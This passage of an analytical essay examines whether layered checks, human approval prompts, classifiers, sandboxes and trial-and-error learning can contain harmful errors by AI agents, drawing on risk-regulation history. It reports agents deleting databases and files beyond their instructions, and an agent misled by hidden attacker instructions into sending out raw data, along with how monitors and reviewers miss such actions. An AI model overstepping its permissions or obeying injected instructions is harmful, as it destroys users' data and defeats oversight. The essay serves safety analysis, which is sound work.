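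The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks in which an innocent-looking tool deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When the agent ran without an approver, 72% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With five approvers that relied on text, the rate ranged from 63% to 94%. These approvers tended to block both a dangerous command and its safe twin, or neither. Using several of them together would probably add little protection, because the text they all read lacked the information they needed.

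Wu and colleagues then built something close to the shield that Shah and colleagues recommend. Their system runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace and records what changes. A separate AI approver uses that record to decide whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. Harm fell to 8% of the dangerous tasks, and the system blocked only 1% of the safe twins. This is good evidence for the sceptics, because a check that uses a different kind of information doesn't have to share the other checks' blind spot.

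The researchers designed those tasks around the weakness their system fixes. On another benchmark, with more varied dangers, the improvement was smaller, with the share of harmful outcomes falling from about 20% without approval to 6.7%. Restoring the copy also can't undo effects that leave it, so the system had no network access during the tests. An agent that has to send payments or emails can't work entirely in such a copy.

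### More agents and more attempts

Small chances add up when there are many attempts. If agents make a million dangerous errors a year and 1 in 10,000 gets through, 100 get through each year. The sceptics reasonably answer that adding independent checks reduces the risk faster than adding agents raises it. A company with ten times as many agents needs only one more check that misses 10% of errors to keep the number getting through the same. With eight such independent checks and a million dangerous errors a year, an average of one would get through every century.

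That answer fails if some errors defeat every check. In the second column of the table, about 10,000 of the million errors (1%) get through whether the company has four checks or eight. The dispute about scale therefore depends on what share of errors defeat every check.

Human review is harder to expand as the number of agents grows than automatic checking, since a company can simply run another copy of a checking program. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers who face too much fast-moving work start to trust the output, approve requests by reflex and eventually lose the skills they need to judge them. This can go on for a long time before a failure exposes it. If one of the four independent checks is a person whose miss rate rises from 10% to 80% under the extra work, each error becomes eight times as likely to get through (1 in 1,250 instead of 1 in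 10,000), and there are also more errors.

### Actions that are harmful only in combination

Checks usually cover one action at a time, but many individually harmless actions can cause harm together. Suppose thousands of companies use copies of the same model to manage their cash. If every copy reads the same worrying story about a bank and moves its company's deposits elsewhere, each transfer is legal and sensible and would pass a check, but together the transfers could make the bank fail.

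This example fits awkwardly into the categories that Shah and colleagues use. As in a structural risk, no single agent is at fault, but structural risks are supposed to leave plenty of time to react, and a bank run can take an afternoon. A sceptic can answer that societies already protect themselves against crowds. Exchanges pause trading when prices move too fast, and a bank could slow large withdrawals. Such limits work even if nobody knows why the crowd is moving, but somebody has to have set a limit on the right total beforehand, and there may be none for the new kinds of work that agents do.

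Different models can make the same error. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four coding agents from different developers were given the same request to tidy up a project, and three destroyed the same old settings file. One example can't show how common this is, but it is a reason to doubt that a company's models will err independently just because they come from different suppliers.

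A single agent can also reach a harmful result through steps that all look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file's name is not suspicious. The extra steps add chances to catch the error only if someone connects them.

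In their scenario, an attacker's hidden instructions mislead the agent, but an honest misunderstanding could produce the same steps. Their remedy is a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. It detected 89% of 120 attempts to break the user's rules. When the researchers let it block actions, one agent did something unsafe in 5% of cases, down from 43%. The sceptics can therefore say that checks on a whole sequence are possible, though few approval prompts include them today.

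### Approval before irreversible actions

People can't easily review everything an agent does, but perhaps they could review the few actions that nobody can undo. Irreversible actions made up under 1% of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled, which seems few enough to review carefully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, worked partly in this way. It asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

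The plan works only if someone or something recognises those actions, and people often disagree about which actions are risky. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52.

Automated checks can miss errors too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes using a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, to approve actions in place of users. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it allowed 17% of them. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

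The classifier's quick first stage missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage reviews the flagged actions and cuts the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4%, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Reducing misses would therefore mean interrupting people more often, which makes them less careful.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably safe, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced an ordinary command with a clearly dangerous one, which the testers had to approve or refuse. The classifier judged the same commands. The table shows the results, with some counts worked out by subtraction.

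| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The table also shows that the two checks failed together slightly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. 110 commands got past both, compared with about 100 expected. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Adding a tester to the classifier would have lowered the share missed only from 11.0% to 10.4%, mainly because testers caught so few commands overall.

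Anthropic was making a case for its own product, and the testers worked on a practice project where a bad command could not hurt them. People may be more careful with their own files. The commands behind the 89% figure were also obviously dangerous. When Wu and colleagues tested the same approval system on tasks with hidden dangers, using another company's model as the classifier, 63% of the tasks still ended in harm.

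Evidence from ordinary use also suggests that approval is a weak check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even attentive users could not have made an informed choice.

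Better approval prompts seem to help. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 960 requests. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 33% when they could also see the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions, and to 24% when the same facts were arranged to explain the action's consequences, though this last improvement could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than in real work, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than most users.

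Sceptics can also propose asking people for approval less often. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people pay attention to some decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that a system that refers five actions a day to a person can be safer than one that refers 500. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

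Having people review only the actions a classifier flags is probably the best use of their attention, but it turns two checks into something closer to one. Even a perfect reviewer can't catch a dangerous action that the classifier doesn't flag, so if the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, at least 17% get through.

Trust can also grow faster than it should. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that repeated good experiences make people rely on a system more, while severe failures may be too rare to correct this reliance. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and does not measure it, but it fits the testers' declining attention. Sceptics can reply that companies could give reviewers the missing experience of failure by testing them with deliberate errors.

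### Evidence that would favour either side

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends such tests, in which a company plants known errors in an agent's work and counts how many the user catches. A company could also send planted errors through all of its checks at once. Suppose it plants 500 in the four-checks example. If the checks fail independently, there is a 95% chance that none gets through. If 1% of errors get past every check, about five should get through, and the chance of seeing none is under 1%. A fairly small test could therefore distinguish these two cases, which a record of caught errors cannot do.

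The test works only if the planted errors include the kind that gets past every check, in about the right proportion. The people who designed the checks are the least likely to think of those errors, so outsiders should write some of them and others should come from real incidents. A company that planted only obviously dangerous commands would learn little about the errors that Wu and colleagues studied.

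Investigations of serious incidents could also test the sceptics' view. It would be more plausible if investigators usually found several unrelated failures behind each incident, and if early checks stopped most near misses. Evidence against it would include finding that one misunderstanding often disabled several checks, or that the last check was often the only one that worked. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had three warnings in six weeks and still let the tests continue. If it had an independent 10% chance of missing each warning, it would miss all three once in 1,000 times. One incident that people noticed because it went wrong can't show that the chances were linked, but a collection of such cases could.

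The sceptics would also be right to feel reassured if the number of serious incidents stayed flat while agents took many times more actions. Approval would look like a real safeguard if reviewers who saw only a few important requests a day, about their own work, caught nearly all planted errors. Anthropic's testers and the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues didn't review under those conditions, so their results don't rule out that such reviewers could do this.

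## Whether trial and error is safe when some errors are final

Investigating incidents and planting errors are ways of learning from failure. Long before AI agents existed, political scientists argued about how far to trust this kind of learning, mostly in debates over nuclear power and chemicals. Some held that societies become safer by trying new things and correcting what goes wrong. Others thought this was reckless when a single error might be too large to correct or might be discovered too late.

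### Wildavsky's case for taking risks

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended learning from error in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that people can't know all the consequences of something new, so they have to use it and fix what goes wrong. Early users suffer most of the harm, and later users get a safer version. A society that demands a guarantee against error before every trial can't try anything new, and he thought the steam engine would have failed such a test.

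He distinguished anticipation, which prevents harm, from resilience, which overcomes difficulties after they occur, and he wanted a balance between them. He thought a society should guard against the most likely or most dangerous harms and deal with the rest as they come. He also thought it should keep several sources of energy, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry. He argued that guarding against every conceivable harm would cost so much that only large organisations could afford it. These organisations would tend to respond to a surprise in the same way, so if that response was wrong, they would all make the same mistake.

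Wildavsky developed this into a general theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm but thought resilience was usually better. According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist James Short's 1990 review of this and several other books, Wildavsky preferred prevention when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. Otherwise he favoured more resilience, because preventive measures might do more harm than good.

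That rule depends on what people know, not on whether they could recover. It would call for resilience against a harm that is both unpredictable and permanent, although nobody can recover from such a harm. Ten years earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover" in a society where the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe. Wildavsky's disagreement with his critics was therefore largely about how often societies are in that position.

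### Errors that teach too late

The political philosopher Robert Goodin thought that nuclear power was in that position. In 1980, he argued that trial and error is rational only if people can recognise errors promptly, correct them, and tolerate the damage they cause. Harm from radiation could go unrecognised for too long, because a cancer may appear decades after the exposure that caused it. Of the errors in premise 3, hidden ones break the first condition, irreversible ones the second, and fast ones often the third.

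In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the argument to its most extreme case, human extinction. Nobody would be left to learn from extinction, so people have to act on foresight. The fact that it has never happened is also weak evidence of safety, because nobody could look back on a history that contained it.

Bostrom's point rules out learning from the event itself, but people can still learn from smaller events. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough that it doesn't reach everyone. Survivors can learn from any disaster that gets past one layer and stops at the next. Many catastrophes would also leave most people alive. If an AI agent permanently destroyed one country's land records, other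 countries could learn to back up their own more carefully.

As with accidents in other industries, people can learn about final errors from small ones only when the same flaw causes both. Suppose 1,000 companies use an agent with a flaw that causes a harmless error in 10% of companies each year and a permanent loss in 0.1%. Together they should expect 100 harmless errors and one permanent loss a year. The first harmless error should occur after about four days, with only about a 1 in 100 chance that a permanent loss occurs before it (0.001 ÷ 0.101). Trial and error works very well in this case if somebody recognises that warning and fixes the flaw immediately.

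If the fix takes a month, the 1,000 companies together face about a 1 in 12 chance of a permanent loss while they wait. A trial with only ten companies would cut that to about 1 in 1,200, which is the argument for releasing a system in stages.

Now suppose the flaw causes the same permanent losses but no harmless errors. A year's trial with ten companies would end without incident 99% of the time. The developer would then release the agent to all 1,000 companies, having learned almost nothing from the trial, and there would still be an average of one permanent loss a year. Wildavsky's argument fits the first flaw and Goodin's fits the second, so both could be right about different errors in the same system.

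### How regulators handled dangerous technologies

Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, asked why dangerous civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and global warming. They expected trial and error to work poorly for these risks, because an error could affect the whole planet, have irreversible effects and go unnoticed for years. Evidence that the insecticide DDT was harmful took about 25 years to accumulate.

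Farmers began spraying arsenic compounds on crops in the 1860s and 1870s, and beekeepers soon noticed that their bees were dying. Early entomologists confirmed that the spray was killing them by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting and spraying it as usual. By the 1890s, experts were advising farmers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming. In 1919, Boston's health department began seizing apples and pears, some with more than 20 times the arsenic level accepted in world trade. Washing methods improved, and governments set legal limits. Morone and Woodhouse concluded that, by the 1980s, most Americans were probably safer from pesticides than they had been a generation or two earlier.

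People learned a great deal from these errors because many of them were visible. Beekeepers had a direct interest in their bees, and shoppers could sometimes see the residue on fruit. Slower harms did more damage before anyone corrected them. In some orchards, arsenic built up in the soil to more than 40 times its natural level, and new trees struggled to survive.

Nuclear regulators assumed that people would make errors and required reactors that could withstand them, with wide safety margins, backup systems and a containment structure. They never relied on ordinary trial and error. The accident at Three Mile Island tested their approach. Managers, operators, maintenance staff and designers had all made errors, but the accident exposed people living within 50 miles to, on average, less than 1% of the radiation they got each year from natural sources. It still ruined the reactor and was a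 financial disaster for its owner.

The clearest success came in genetic engineering. In the 1970s, scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape from laboratories and cause epidemics. The US National Institutes of Health banned six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest, using both physical barriers and bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. As experience grew, the institutes gradually lifted all the bans and most of the containment rules. Researchers learned by trial and error, but only after regulators had made it very unlikely that an error would be final.

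People can also learn about a danger without first making the error in full. Scientists warned of damage to the ozone layer from theory and computer models before anyone had measured serious harm, and the United States then banned most aerosol sprays that used the suspect chemicals. Morone and Woodhouse, writing before the Montreal Protocol of 1987, thought international action unlikely, but in that treaty countries agreed to cut production of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

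They were least confident about global warming. Governments were paying for research but taking no other action, although scientists suspected that most of the warming from gases already released had yet to appear. By the time people could see the error clearly, much more warming would be unavoidable.

Morone and Woodhouse drew five strategies from these cases: protect against the worst outcomes, err on the side of caution, test before use, set priorities, and learn from experience. They attributed the good record partly to these strategies and partly to luck, and warned that some consequences might not have appeared yet.

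Their method also limits what the record can prove. They began with technologies that had not caused a catastrophe in the one country they studied, so they could not compare them with cases where similar strategies had failed. In 1984, a leak of pesticide chemicals at Bhopal in India killed several thousand people, but including other countries would have changed the question they set out to answer.

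### The case for resilience with AI

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make an argument about AI much like Wildavsky's, with resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. They give developers and the organisations that use AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They expect that companies will often have good commercial reasons to prevent them, and they want regulation to fill the gaps.

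Their optimism also rests on the factual claim that organisations adopt AI slowly where errors could do serious harm. They list about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most of these use simple, decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much each round of testing could expand on the last. If AI spreads this slowly, people have time to learn from small errors before the stakes rise.

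One of their examples is a tool that the health software company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. This was partly because it used antibiotic prescriptions as a clue, and doctors often prescribe antibiotics once they already suspect sepsis. Wildavsky could say that only real use exposed the flaw. Goodin could answer that a missed case produces no alarm, so someone has to compare the predictions with what happened to patients, and some of those patients may already have died.

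The evidence for slow adoption is weaker for agents. The essay mostly lists tools that institutions buy and regulators can inspect, whereas one person can give an agent access to important data in an afternoon. Lemkin, for example, did not need approval from a board or regulator to use the Replit agent that deleted his database.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the risks come mainly from deploying AI, so the speed of development matters less. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against this because it began in a test inside OpenAI, so slower adoption by customers would not have prevented it. An honest mistake during a test could also reach an outside system.

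The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of AI's effect on jobs but not their view of its safety. He argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it gains dangerous abilities its developers didn't expect, and that this could justify "extraordinary" government action, including stopping companies from selling some products.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, in a newsletter post that builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They consider a government measure more extraordinary the more it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They think such measures can be justified but need stronger reasons, especially if a less restrictive alternative would work. They add that restricting access to AI creates a single point of failure, since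 rivals can match the leading systems within months, while resilience spreads the defences across society.

Their post is about misuse, and parts of it apply less well to mistakes. A restriction on a developer doesn't fall on the criminal who misuses its model, but when an agent destroys data by mistake, the developer or the company using the agent is usually responsible, so the restriction falls on the right party. It also matters less if rivals catch up, because a hospital that keeps an unproven agent away from its infusion pumps protects its own patients whatever other hospitals do. Resilience is a viable alternative only for harm that people can repair, such as a wrong payment that a bank can refund, and not for a patient's death.

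### Whether lessons carry over from weaker to stronger AI systems

Learning from small errors helps much less if AI systems change before developers can apply what they learned. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI abilities won't jump suddenly as computing power and research effort grow. If they are right, developers can test their safeguards on each generation and find flaws before the next. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of a sudden takeoff, and think people will be better able to prepare for more advanced AI as it comes closer.

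There is some evidence that lessons carry over, since the previous model's rates of misbehaviour predicted GPT-5.4's about as well overall as OpenAI's rehearsal did. But they predicted less accurately than the rehearsal where rates changed a lot, and developers most need to anticipate those large changes.

A more basic problem is that weaker systems can't make some of the errors that matter. An AI system that can't design a working chemical compound can't accidentally design a dangerous one, so years of experience with it would include no errors of that kind. Limited access has the same effect, since an agent that has only edited spreadsheets has had no chance to make mistakes with power grids.

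The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, because a dangerously capable system with the wrong aims would leave no second chance. He was writing about misaligned systems, but people may well have more than one chance with a system that makes honest mistakes, because it isn't trying to defeat its safeguards. His argument still applies to any mistake that becomes possible only at a new level of ability and can't be undone the first time it happens.

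Lessons from one pesticide did not carry over well to the next. After using arsenic, farmers wanted something as effective but less poisonous to people, and DDT seemed to provide it. But DDT did its main harm by lasting for years in the environment and killing fish and birds. People who checked it for the problems they knew from arsenic would have been reassured. Houseflies in Sweden also became resistant to DDT within two years of its introduction, so even what people had learned about its benefits went out of date.

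Some lessons depend very little on which system made the error. A backup that restores a deleted database works whichever model deleted it, and a spending limit stops a wrong payment however capable the agent is. Lessons about a model's behaviour are less likely to hold for the next model. If reviewers learn that an agent makes mistakes mainly in long calculations, this may mislead them when the next model is good at calculations but misreads instructions.

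Developers could measure how well each kind of lesson lasts. They could leave a safeguard designed around one model's errors unchanged and measure what share of the next model's errors it misses in a sealed test environment. If that share stays low over several generations of models, that would support the view that lessons from one model carry over to the next. The test would still leave out errors that neither model can yet make.

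### When society recovers but the victims do not

Resilience is a property of a whole society, which can recover even when some of its members don't. Wildavsky openly accepted this in his "rule of sacrifice," which holds that the whole stays stable only if its parts face risks, as when an economy adapts because some firms fail.

Short objected that this counts total benefits and harms with little regard for who gets them. People whose lives might be damaged by others' errors have little reason to take comfort in uncertain benefits to society. He also doubted that companies' short-term interests lead them to the kind of trial and error that makes people safer, since companies, governments and unions had all cut corners or put their own interests first.

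Suppose a hospital tries an AI system that adjusts drug infusions. In its first year, five patients die who would otherwise have lived. The hospital finds the flaw, and over the next ten years the system saves 50 patients. On a simple count, the trial was worth it. If the patients came from one town where everyone had the same chances of being harmed or saved, a resident might reasonably have agreed to the trial in advance. The trial is much harder to defend if the deaths occurred in a clinic for poor patients and the lives were saved in hospitals those patients couldn't afford.

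Wildavsky also appealed to fairness, but he worried about the people harmed by caution. He argued that safer, more expensive energy would hurt poor people most because they need new resources to improve their lives. A defender of medical AI could similarly argue that patients who can't get a doctor lose most when regulators delay a tool that might help them.

Consent reduces the problem but does not remove it. Medical trials recruit volunteers, tell them the risks and stop early if too many come to harm. Most people affected by an AI agent's mistake have not agreed to the risk. The executives whose records Replit's agent deleted had no say in Lemkin's decision to use it.

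### What caution can cost

Refusing a trial leaves existing dangers in place. In the Boston hospitals that Leape and colleagues studied, for example, staff rarely caught a nurse's error in giving a drug. If an AI system could safely prevent half of such errors, each year of delay would lead to injuries that the system would have prevented. This harm would be easy to overlook, because nobody records an injury as the result of not using a system.

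Caution can also replace a known danger with an unknown one. According to a summary on the website Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky argued that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use might lead people to use substitutes they knew much less about. Similarly, a rule that bans one well-tested agent from a task might push companies towards a new model that the rule doesn't yet cover.

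However, these drawbacks count more against blocking trials altogether than against making them safer. Genetic engineers lost some time to the early restrictions but kept experimenting. An agent working on a sealed copy of a company's files, as in the system Wu and colleagues built, can also keep making errors and learning from them. A sealed copy doesn't help with real payments, but a developer might start with small ones that the bank can recall, then slowly raise the limit.

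Waiting for better evidence can be the dangerous choice. Morone and Woodhouse point out that delay over global warming was not cautious, because emissions continued while governments waited. The same is true when companies keep giving AI agents more access while researchers try to work out how often the agents cause serious harm.

### Disagreements about facts and values

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes, but others depend on what people care about.

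| Question | Kind of disagreement | Evidence or argument that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Do final errors give smaller warnings first? | Fact | Whether serious incidents share causes with earlier minor ones |
| Do lessons from one AI model hold for the next? | Fact | How many of a new model's errors the old safeguards catch |
| How quickly do people give agents powers that matter? | Fact | Surveys of what agents can reach and change |
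| How much harm does delay cause? | Mostly fact | Comparisons with how well people do the same work |
| May some people bear harm so that others become safer? | Value | Consent, compensation and who receives the benefit |
| How much proof should a restriction need? | Value, informed by facts | The cost of wrongly restricting compared with wrongly allowing |
| How much do people not yet born matter? | Value | Theories of what we owe to future generations |

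The last question partly explains why Bostrom and Wildavsky disagree. Bostrom thinks human extinction would be far worse than a disaster that kills most people, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. On this view, even a small chance of extinction can outweigh large ordinary benefits. Wildavsky worried that treating the future this way gives it infinite weight and penalises people alive today. He preferred to leave later generations richer and more capable, and to trust them to make their own choices.

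People can disagree about who should bear the burden of proof because they differ on probabilities, on values, or on both. Kapoor and Narayanan put the burden on those who want a precautionary restriction, partly because they value liberty. Someone who puts it on the developer may agree with them about every probability. Morone and Woodhouse similarly argued that scientists could estimate how much the planet would warm, but that deciding how soon to act required "a political judgment".

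Values can also slip into estimates that look factual. Wildavsky complained that risk assessors weigh each outcome by how bad it is and then add a margin "to be conservative", which counts their dislike of the risk twice. His complaint is fair where the probability is well known. Where nobody has seen the failure, as with a catastrophe caused by an AI agent, the margin partly reflects real uncertainty. A clean record is consistent with a failure rate of zero and with a small positive one, and choosing which to plan for is a decision about how to act under uncertainty. Someone who plans for the higher rate should therefore state that choice separately from the evidence, so that people with different values can use the same figures.
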